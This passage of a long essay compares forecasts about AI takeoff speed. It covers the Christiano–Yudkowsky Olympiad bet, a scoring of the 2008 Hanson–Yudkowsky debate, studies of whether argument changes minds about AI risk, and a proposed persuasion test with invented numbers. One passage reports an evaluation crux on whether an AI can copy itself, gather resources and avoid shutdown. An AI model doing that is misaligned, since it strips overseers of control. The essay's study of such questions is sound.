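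He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about 7 after 5,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, they grow to about 148,000. A smooth change in the design can therefore cause an abrupt change in what the machine does.

Christiano answered the argument about chimpanzees by saying that evolution didn't select for usefulness, whereas AI developers do, so they will find the useful intermediate steps that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky replied that what evolution selected for doesn't matter here. He argued that a few changes to a chimpanzee's genes produced a mind that could build nuclear plants, so small changes that greatly widen a mind's abilities must be possible, and AI developers might come across one.

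Cotra, who joined a later session, compared the two views using the history of flight. According to the log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, she said that Christiano also believes in sudden firsts like the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk. But he thinks AI has already had its first flight, in an early neural network such as AlexNet, and is now going through the equivalent of the decades of investment that turned a flimsy prototype into airlines. Yudkowsky thinks AI's first flight is still to come and will matter immediately. A student's summary of the logs, *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, calls the two positions gradualism and catastrophism.

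### Bets that fell through

The search for bets began when Yudkowsky insulted people who found Christiano's essay convincing, writing that they were the sort who get "caught flatfooted" by systems like AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano replied that neither had surprised him much and that anyone making such a charge must have predictions of their own. He offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky liked.

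This was hard because Yudkowsky's confident claims are about what happens after AI has become very capable. He thinks the period before that is mostly unpredictable. When he says something could happen next year, he may only mean that he can't rule it out.

In her session, Cotra proposed a bet on a basket of tests. Researchers can plot AI systems' scores on each test against system size, and Yudkowsky could bet that several of these trends would break upwards within two or three years. He liked the idea in principle but did not expect the terms to work. He thought that if he pointed to a trend towards faster jumps past human level, Christiano would say it fitted his own view and bet on it too. He also expected scores on popular tests to stay on trend, partly because developers aim at them. Both men thought their own view fitted the present well, so both would forecast the next few years by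 extending the same trends.

Yudkowsky then named some events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. These included ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion on training one AI model, and the world economy doubling in four years. Christiano didn't expect the programmer salaries either, and he thought the $10 trillion training run would come only after the danger had passed. He was willing to bet on growth, and he gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end, when the winnings would be of little use to him.

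Yudkowsky considered putting his $6,000 retirement account into whatever Christiano and his allies recommended, so he would notice if their way of thinking worked. That would have tested them as investors, and their picks could have done well for reasons unrelated to takeoff.

Christiano's best suggestion was to make many small bets. If Yudkowsky thinks crazy things happen often and Christiano thinks they happen rarely, Yudkowsky can assign a probability of 20% to each of five surprising events and Christiano can assign 5%. If none happens, the odds that Christiano has the better view grow by a factor of (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4. They never put together a list of five such events, but Yudkowsky did name theorem proving as a subject on which he might be more optimistic about AI than Christiano.

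### Gold by 2025

A public competition, the IMO Grand Challenge, already existed for an AI that could win gold, and forecasters on the site Metaculus gave it about an 8% chance of success by 2025. Christiano at first said that the goal was significantly more than five years away. His probability then rose several times, mostly because he examined the question more closely:

| Christiano's forecast | What had changed |
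|---|---|
| About 1% for a win in 2024 | First reaction |
| Perhaps 2% | A little more thought |
| Under 4% by the end of 2025 | A later deadline |
| 8% for gold by 2025, and 4% for solving the hardest problem | He had read ten years of past papers |

He learned from the papers that contestants had won gold by solving only four of the six problems more often than he remembered. He judged that a very impressive program would probably fail in four of the ten years, could win with difficulty in another four, and could plausibly win in the other two. It would also get a new attempt every year.

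Yudkowsky spent less time on it. He said "at least 16%", twice the Metaculus figure, and then noticed that the Grand Challenge required developers to publish their system before the contest. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restricted his forecast to whether AI would have the ability by the end of 2025. Christiano didn't care about publication either, so they dropped the condition, under which a capable AI could have failed to count because its developer kept it secret.

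Hearing Christiano's estimate of 1% made Yudkowsky nervous, and he suspected he should change his own estimate in response. He argued that they should still compare the numbers they had reached before listening to each other, since those reflect their different views.

In February 2022, after OpenAI announced a program that had solved two Olympiad problems, Christiano wrote up the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). An AI built before the contest had to win gold under the Grand Challenge's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. He also defined the "hardest problem" as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and as problem 6 otherwise.

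Readers immediately found weaknesses in the rule. Some problems that are very hard for people, including certain inequalities, are routine for a program that can do long algebraic calculations. Christiano estimated a 10% chance that one of the four contests would have such an inequality in the hardest position, and a 50% chance that a serious program would solve it. That route alone gives 5%, more than his 4% for the whole forecast. A former juror for a similar contest added that in a lucky year, such as 2015, a specialized program might win gold without coming close to solving the hardest problem.

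### What the bet was worth

A standard way to compare two forecasters after the event is to divide the probability that the first gave to the actual outcome by the probability that the second gave, then take the logarithm to base 2. The result is in bits, and each bit doubles the odds that the first forecaster has the better model.

If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. A reader who had trusted them equally would favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 after a gold medal, but Christiano by only 1.1 to 1 after four years without one. This is fair because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely.

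Nadia and Tom's forecasts are much further apart, so they would learn more from a single result:

| | If it happens | If it doesn't | Average gain for whoever gave the right probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold: 16% against 8% | 1 bit to Yudkowsky | 0.13 bits to Christiano | 0.04–0.05 bits |
| Nadia's monitor: 75% against 30% | 1.32 bits to Nadia | 1.49 bits to Tom | 0.62–0.64 bits |

Christiano and Yudkowsky would need 20 to 25 bets like theirs to get one bit of evidence on average, while Nadia and Tom would need about two. Someone suggested finding an event to which Yudkowsky gave well over 50%. Yudkowsky replied that it would be very difficult to find anything in the next five years to which he gave 75% and Christiano 25%.

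Christiano originally wrote that if Yudkowsky won, people who had been giving both men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter thought 1.05 times was more reasonable, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano basically agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. The formula compares two forecasts that each took at most a few hours' thought, so the better forecast might not have come from the better theory of AI.

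He was more definite about his own views, and said beforehand how much a gold medal would change them. He didn't give figures for the opposite result, but they follow from his 8%, because his probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities he might hold later:

| Question | Before | After a gold medal | After no gold medal, by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, roughly as important as the Industrial Revolution, by 2040 | 25% | About 40% | 23.7% |
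| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% |

His reason for the second change was that a gold medal would suggest that progress depended more on how much engineering effort people chose to put in and less on a slow, steady increase in the size of AI systems. It would also suggest that he was too confident in his picture of the future.

Christiano also listed what the result would not show. He and Yudkowsky favoured similar methods for proving theorems, so it wouldn't reveal much about the nature of intelligence. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result couldn't test whether people should trust trends. The field had attracted little money, so a leap there would be weak evidence about crowded fields, where he expects smooth progress. And since proving theorems earns hardly anything, the result had no bearing on whether companies would invest heavily in profitable AI before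 takeoff. He thought many other questions did bear on these points, but he and Yudkowsky hadn't found one they disagreed on.

### July 2025

OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level results in July 2025. Each company's system solved five of the six problems and failed on problem 6, the hardest that year under Christiano's rule. He had said in advance that gold without the hardest problems would change his mind in the same direction, but somewhat less.

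For a short time it was unclear whether OpenAI's announcement had settled the bet. One commenter thought it didn't yet meet the bet's standards, while another thought it met Yudkowsky's wording, which was about whether the ability existed by the end of 2025. A reader had opened a prediction market on the question in 2022, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Christiano apparently wrote its rules, since they refer to "our discussion at the time". They allowed no partial credit but accepted a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The market resolved to "yes", and a commenter under the original post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

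Yudkowsky beat Christiano by one bit, but the market's forecast was better than either man's. In early 2022 one trader had pushed its price down from 58% to 40% and thought this was a good trade. Someone who had adopted the 40% would have beaten Yudkowsky by log₂(0.40/0.16), or 1.3 bits. Few people had traded at that point, so the price may have been partly luck. But Christiano also believed at the time that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, and this made him uneasy about the bet. He would have preferred a question on which Yudkowsky held the unusual view. A researcher could expect gold by 2025 without sharing any of Yudkowsky's opinions about takeoff.

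Yudkowsky deserves some credit beyond the one bit. In 2021 he complained that people who say something won't happen for five years tend to keep saying so until shortly before it happens, and he doubted that anyone could see much more than two years ahead. Christiano had estimated "significantly more than 5 years" for something that took less than four.

A commenter under the bet wrote that by the time the argument "got here" they had lost track of which models of AI the disagreement came from. They had half forgotten that slow takeoff and powerful AI arriving late were separate claims, because Christiano seemed to believe both.

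That distinction matters in judging the evidence up to late 2026. AI went from solving two Olympiad mathematics problems in early 2022 to 27 out of 30 in a set of geometry problems by April 2024, a silver medal that July and gold a year later. This progress looks gradual, as Christiano would expect, but it was faster than he thought likely. In August 2026 the *AI 2027* forecasters also thought that events were only a little behind their very fast scenario. Neither man's central prediction can be judged yet. World output hasn't doubled within four years, and no AI has suddenly left the rest of the world behind. Both models still fit what has happened, because Christiano's doubling could lie ahead and Yudkowsky expects the economy to stay on trend until AI makes that sudden jump.

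### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had earlier argued about the same question for years without recording probabilities. They debated takeoff on Overcoming Bias in 2008, met for a live debate in 2011 and wrote further summaries until 2013. The collected text runs to about 700 pages.

Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself within weeks or even hours until it was far more intelligent than anything else. He called this "FOOM". He thought a few deep insights separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, and that a small group might find them, as his own institute then hoped to do. He also expected the first AI that became good at redesigning itself to keep the gains, because its improvements wouldn't fit anyone else's system.

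Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster, but he thought the whole economy would accelerate together. In his view, useful technologies consist of thousands of small improvements by many people, who copy and trade them. He expected that as AI matured, developers would settle on similar designs and sharing would become easier. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the process Hanson imagined to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions.

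In 2023 the LessWrong user 1a3orn went through the collected debate to see whose predictions had done better. The resulting post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, considers only claims on which strong evidence had arrived by then. For each claim, 1a3orn asked who would have been more surprised by the following 15 years, someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky.

| Claim that Yudkowsky made and Hanson doubted | The evidence, according to 1a3orn | Who did better |
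|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, is a dead end for AI | Modern systems have no need for it | Yudkowsky |
| AI will arrive before computer copies of human brains | AI is well on its way, and brain copies are as distant as ever | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| AI systems won't easily exchange what they have learned | Developers routinely reuse parts of one neural network in another | Hanson |
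| Improvements to one AI project won't help others much | Nearly everyone uses similar designs, so improvements spread | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing power | Hanson |
| Human knowledge matters little if the AI has the right design | AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but GPT-4 learned from a large share of human writing | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |
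| Simple designs will handle many subjects | They do, but Yudkowsky may not have predicted it | Depends on the reading |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and that reasonable weightings ranged from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

The last row shows the problem with relying on memory. During his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he had once pointed out to Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", as a hint that one design can serve many purposes. 1a3orn searched the collected debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it somewhere else, but readers can't credit him with the prediction unless they can find it.

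### Who chooses what to score?

The result depends largely on which claims 1a3orn chose to count. Developers can share both knowledge and improvements because their systems have become alike, so the third and fourth rows are close to being one prediction. If they count as one, the five clearer rows become four and the score is two each. 1a3orn would still put Hanson ahead, because the claim about computing power seems more important than the one about Cyc. That judgement is reasonable, but it is 1a3orn's own and isn't based on anything the debaters agreed on.

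A commenter suspected that the post interpreted some of Hanson's predictions in ways he wouldn't have accepted. A reviewer valued the post overall but thought it misjudged the evidence on several points. In an earlier argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, two people largely agreed about what had happened but disagreed about which developments mattered in judging Hanson's predictions. One was amazed that anyone could see the past decade as a victory for Hanson, when very simple programs had turned out to have such general abilities. The other agreed that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and about AI needing many specialized parts, but thought he had been right about computing power and human knowledge.

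Another reviewer was harsher, comparing this kind of writing to astrology. Astrologers are good at making statements that later readers will interpret as correct predictions, which is a different skill from forecasting. The reviewer said that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true after its time has passed, it may have been astrology all along. The Olympiad bet passes this test because readers hardly dispute who won it, even though they can dispute what the gold medal means.

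1a3orn advised ignoring anyone who claims a great track record without pointing to specific predictions, and not relying heavily on abstractions that haven't yet predicted anything. Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for much the same thing two years earlier.

### Are the checkable events the wrong ones?

Both cases support the objection that people can bet only on events they can check, which are rarely the events they disagree about. Christiano's list of things the Olympiad wouldn't show covers most of his dispute with Yudkowsky. The scoring of the 2008 debate leaves out its main question, whether one AI will suddenly outgrow the world, because nobody can answer it yet.

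But the objection only partly applies to the Olympiad. Three years before the result, Christiano said that a gold medal would move him from 30% to 50% on hard takeoff, which was the main question. Only he made such a commitment, though. Yudkowsky didn't say what he would conclude if four contests passed without a gold medal, and since he had put the chance of one at 16%, he would have had little reason to change his mind. As with Nadia and Tom's test, the result could substantially change only one side's view.

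The failed bets were also useful because they showed that Christiano and Yudkowsky expect nearly the same things in the near future. A reader who treats each impressive new AI system as evidence for one of them over the other is probably mistaken, since most of these systems fit a trend that both men would have expected to continue.

A better test would use an event closer to the crux. Christiano expects that after AI first doubles the speed of AI research, the next doubling will take something like six months. Yudkowsky thinks that AI could go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month, or possibly an hour. A test of these predictions would resolve before takeoff was over, at least if Christiano is right, but its terms would be hard to define. When Christiano asked whether it was possible to measure how fast AI researchers make progress, Yudkowsky answered "obviously not" and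 asked what the vertical axis of such a graph would be. They would have to agree on a measure before the first doubling, because afterwards each could choose the one that made his own forecast look right.

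## Measuring whether anyone changed their mind

A bet can show whose forecast was better, but not whether the argument around it changed anyone's mind. Finding that out requires asking people what they think before and after the exchange. As far as the published posts and logs show, nobody did this with the readers of titotal's critique, the MIRI conversations or *AI Timelines*. The three forecasters in *AI Timelines* came closest, since they gave medians at the start and a reader asked about those medians a year later. But by then they had also seen a year of AI progress, and Cotra said test results had changed her view.

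The closest measurements come from outside LessWrong: a study of people who disagreed about AI risk, a Reddit forum, two contests on a blog and a public event at Harvard.

### What votes and thanks leave out

Suppose 100 people read a comment by Tom and each casts one ordinary agreement vote, with 60 agreeing and 40 disagreeing. The comment scores +20 whether all 60 already agreed with Tom or 50 of them changed their minds while reading. Karma is even less informative, because people also upvote comments they enjoyed but still disagree with.

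Someone who writes a grateful comment saying "this changed my mind" is probably telling the truth, but nobody knows how many readers who didn't comment kept their view or moved the other way.

Votes did not match changed minds in a contest that Scott Alexander ran on Slate Star Codex, his blog at the time. The contest was for adversarial collaborations, in which two people who disagree research a question together and write a joint account of it. According to Slate Star Codex's *2019 Adversarial Collaboration Winners* (2020), a piece on whether eating less slows ageing won with 26.9% of the vote, and a piece on the ethics of eating meat came second with 26.2%. Alexander quoted ten readers of the meat piece who had changed their habits or meant to, for instance by giving up chicken. He quoted nobody who had done so because of the winner, though he thought it had cleared up a lot of confusion.

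Those ten comments are better evidence than the vote, but Alexander selected them. Nobody knows how many people read the piece and didn't change what they ate.

### Participants and readers

An organiser has to measure participants' and readers' opinions separately, because either group can change its mind without the other. A reader of the first MIRI log came to hold a view close to Yudkowsky's, while Ngo, who had argued with Yudkowsky for hours, did not.

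A text that two opponents sign together doesn't show what they believe either. In Alexander's first contest, in 2018, one team asked whether childhood vaccination should be mandatory. Their piece strongly rejected the idea that vaccines cause disease, and Alexander was excited because a vaccine opponent seemed to have changed his mind. When he asked the participants how it had gone, he learned that the opponent, Mark Davis, hadn't changed his mind. Davis had agreed at the start that the burden of proof was on him, and he accepted that he hadn't met it.

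Slate Star Codex's *Adversarial Collaboration Contest Results* prints reports from most of the participants:

| Question | One partner | The other partner |
|---|---|---|
| Do schools serve advanced students well? | Stopped assuming that most of them are miserable, but still thought schools neglect the bored ones | Thought more about students who find a class too easy, but still believed most of them do fine |
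| Is Islam compatible with liberal democracy? | Did not move towards the other side | Became less confident that they conflict |
| Should vaccination be mandatory? | Accepted that a country can protect its population without a mandate | Still believed that vaccines cause autoimmune disease |
| Should transgender children transition? | Did not move much, but understood better why parents allow it | Accepted that many children later stop wanting to, but still favoured supporting those who do |

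Alexander concluded that almost nobody had changed their mind on the overall question and almost everyone had moderated a little. That is believable but hard to check, because nobody had written down a number beforehand and people remember their old views badly. Yudkowsky's memory of the AlphaGo forecasts was off by 45 percentage points.

The reports also come only from people who finished. In the 2019 contest, 22 of the 30 teams that signed up dropped out. If the pairs who got on worst were the most likely to quit, the finishers will look easier to persuade than people in general. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) has the same limitation. It surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 academic projects of this kind, all of whom had completed a project. They most often came away with a deeper understanding of the problem, and seldom with a clear winner.

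One concession in the table has a clear cause. The supporter of vaccination had said in advance that he would give up on mandates if he saw evidence that countries without them reach high enough vaccination rates. He found that evidence and gave up the point. He recommended that all future collaborators state such conditions, and that a moderator reject impossible ones, such as a demand for 1,000 years of trials. But Alexander doubted that the two collaborators had thought their conditions through, because a country that manages without a mandate may have a different culture or health system.

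### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, ran a much more careful test in April and May 2023. In a tournament the year before, it had found that experts on AI thought human extinction was much more likely than skilled generalist forecasters did, and that neither group persuaded the other. To find out why, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 people argue for eight weeks (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Some readers of the tournament's results, including Alexander, later suspected that the tournament's participants hadn't had enough time to absorb the arguments, and the longer study is also relevant to that question.

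Half of the participants were sceptics who had put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of these sceptics were "superforecasters" with strong forecasting records. The other half were researchers, some of them in AI safety, who knew the subject and were worried about it. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

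The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, while *AI Timelines* took three hours. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when people became combative.

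| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Concerned odds divided by sceptical odds | 333 | 208 |
| Gap in log-odds | 8.4 bits | 7.7 bits |

The last two rows are arithmetic from the medians, and a gap of one bit means that one side's odds are double the other's.

Measured in percentage points, the gap between the two groups shrank by a fifth, and nearly all of the change came from the concerned group. Measured in log-odds, it shrank by only 8%, and more than a third of that came from the sceptics. Log-odds are the better measure of persuasion because they track how much evidence a change requires. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% takes as much evidence as going from 20% to 33%. If each further project narrowed the log-odds gap by the same amount, the two groups would need about 11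 more projects to agree.

Argument may not have produced even that much. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six gave the same outside reason, which was that governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected after GPT-4 came out. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who had corrected a typo. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other side overall. A comparison group that followed the same news for eight weeks without arguing would have helped to separate the effect of argument from the effect of news, but the study didn't have one.

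### Why they stayed apart

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' list of reasons to worry about AI largely matched the concerned group's own, and vice versa. For instance, both groups wrote that killing every last person would be very hard. This resembles an Ideological Turing Test, except that the researchers, rather than the people whose views were being summarized, judged the match. However, some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

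The two groups also didn't find a near-term event that would settle much of their disagreement. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the best 33, participants estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how far apart two people would be, on average, once they knew whether the event had happened.

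One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Arithmetic partly explains this. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Concerned people face a milder version of this constraint. In an example from the study, someone at 25% would drop sharply, to 6.2%, if a certain event happened, but they give it only a 20% chance. If it didn't happen, they would rise to 29.7%.

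The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI actually seeking power. Rosenberg and colleagues found that many advances in AI's abilities, which people argue about constantly, were weak cruxes. In the earlier tournament, the superforecasters had expected an AI to win its first Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the experts in 2030. It happened in July 2025, but a sceptic could admit the mistake and hardly change their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

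A survey on longer-term outcomes found much more agreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, a gap of only 0.6 bits. They differed far more about when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

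This is a substantial narrowing, and an organiser who recorded only the main probability would have missed it. But it may not show a change of mind, because the survey grew out of a participant's suggestion during the project and the two groups may have agreed about the distant future all along.

### People who ask to be persuaded

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue them out of it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers with the Greek letter delta and explains what changed. For *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected more than 20,000 of these discussions from January 2013 to August 2015.

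The poster awarded no delta in about 70% of discussions where challengers had written at least ten replies and the poster had answered at least once. The success rate of about 30% is high compared with anything in the 2021 logs.

A challenger's chance of earning a delta rose at first as they went back and forth with the poster, then fell almost to zero. Only one of roughly 3,000 exchanges in which the challenger wrote five replies earned a delta, and none of the 129 with six or more did. When at least ten people challenged a post, the first two were also three times as likely to succeed as the tenth.

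A poster who has been persuaded has little reason to continue, so the long exchanges are mostly the ones in which several arguments have already failed. These figures therefore don't show that long arguments make people stubborn, and Tan and colleagues make no causal claims about any of their findings. Still, a challenger who has written five replies without success shouldn't expect much from a sixth. That makes Habryka's advice to publish a dialogue after three or four substantial exchanges look sensible, although one message in a dialogue can be longer than a whole Reddit thread.

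The researchers also compared successful replies with unsuccessful ones that used similar words to answer the same post. The successful ones tended to be longer and calmer, contain more links, and share less of their vocabulary with the post. That fits the idea that people change their minds when they hear something new, though the study measured words rather than arguments.

Predicting who was open to persuasion was much harder. People who read two original posts and guessed which author would change their mind did no better than chance, and the researchers' own programs did only slightly better. An organiser who invites people who sound open-minded therefore still needs to measure whether they changed their minds.

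How much of this applies to LessWrong depends on who is arguing. ChangeMyView's posters have to accept that they may be wrong, and many use a pseudonym and have no record to defend. LessWrong organisers often invite debaters because they are known for a position. By 2021, Yudkowsky had been defending his position for well over a decade, and his institute was built on it. The 30% figure is probably far too high for someone like him on the main question. It may be more accurate for small claims, such as Christiano's statement that AI would make human alignment work "obsolete", which he withdrew after a single objection.

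A delta also doesn't record how far someone moved. In the study of AI risk, 11 of the 22 participants moved towards the other group. A yes-or-no measure would have put the rate of change at 50%, but the same people closed only 8% of the gap between the groups.

### An audience before and after

The researchers counted only the ChangeMyView deltas given by the person who posted the opinion. The closest measurement for an audience is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed 89 people at Harvard before and after a talk on AI risk that included a conversation between two sides. Their median probability of existential catastrophe, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

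That is a change of 1.2 bits in one event. In the eight-week study, the concerned group's median moved by 0.4 bits and the sceptics' by 0.3. Audiences may be easier to move than participants, but how much people already knew mattered a lot. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 60% of those with little knowledge of the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs.

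Most regular readers of LessWrong have already seen the main arguments about AI risk, so they are probably closer to the experts. A debate there might have its largest effect on newcomers, whose votes count the least. The Harvard audience had also chosen to attend and already had unusually high estimates. Because everyone heard both the talk and the conversation, the survey can't show whether the conversation made any difference.

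### A test that an organiser could run

A LessWrong organiser could avoid most of these problems with some forms and a few hundred willing readers. Suppose Nadia and Tom agree to hold a dialogue about her monitor. The organiser would take six steps:

1. Choose the questions. The main one is whether the monitor will pass the 85% test next year. But that isn't a crux for Tom, so the organiser should also ask whether companies ought to rely on such monitors.
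2. Have Nadia and Tom each write an essay before they talk. If they write afterwards, what they learned from each other will get into the essays. The two essays together should be about as long as the dialogue.
3. Recruit readers, ask for their probabilities, and then assign them at random to read either the dialogue or the two essays.
4. Ask everyone again just after reading and six months later. Nadia and Tom should answer privately too, so that neither gives way out of politeness or holds out for the audience.
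5. Decide in advance which result will count. Here it is the share of readers whose probability after six months is at least 10 percentage points from where it started.
6. Report how many people in each group stopped reading or answering.

The form should stay the same throughout. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* reports that, in a survey of about 570 people, switching between a text box, a slider and buttons changed people's starting estimates and how far those estimates moved. This machine-written summary is a weak source, but keeping the same form takes no extra work.

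All the results that follow are invented. Nadia and Tom answer like this:

| | Before | Just after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Tom | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.8 bits | 1.5 bits | 2.1 bits |

An organiser who took no measurements after the end of the dialogue would report that it had reduced the disagreement by almost half. Six months later, the disagreement is only a quarter smaller than it was before the dialogue. Even that reduction might be due to something Nadia and Tom read in the meantime, so the organiser should ask them why they changed their views, as the researchers did in the study of AI risk.

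The readers' answers are more informative, because there is a group to compare them with:

| | Read the dialogue | Read the two essays |
|---|---|---|
| Number of readers | 100 | 100 |
| Average probability before | 55% | 55% |
| Average probability six months later | 56% | 56% |
| Moved by at least 10 points | 34 | 22 |

After reading the dialogue, 34 people changed their estimates noticeably, but some went up and some went down, so the changes cancelled out in the average. The organiser can't credit the dialogue with all 34, because 22 people who read the essays also changed their estimates. Some of those 22 were persuaded by an essay, some had seen the news, and some would have given a different number on another day. The dialogue's own contribution is the difference between the two groups, 12 readers in 100.

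With groups this small, the difference could easily be luck. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 24 readers in 100. With 400 people in each group and the same percentages, it would run from 6 to 18, which is enough to conclude that the dialogue had an effect the essays didn't. But 800 readers is a lot for LessWrong, where 363 people voted in the latest Review, so an organiser would probably have to combine results from several dialogues.

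The organiser would also need several dialogues to find out whether readers had moved in the right direction. Suppose the monitor passes its test. A reader who went from 50% to 60% gains 0.26 bits, and would have lost 0.32 bits if the monitor had failed. That one result improves the score of everyone who moved up, whether they understood Nadia's data or just liked her writing. With 20 dialogues on unrelated questions, the organiser could start to see whether people who read them become more accurate than people who read the essays.
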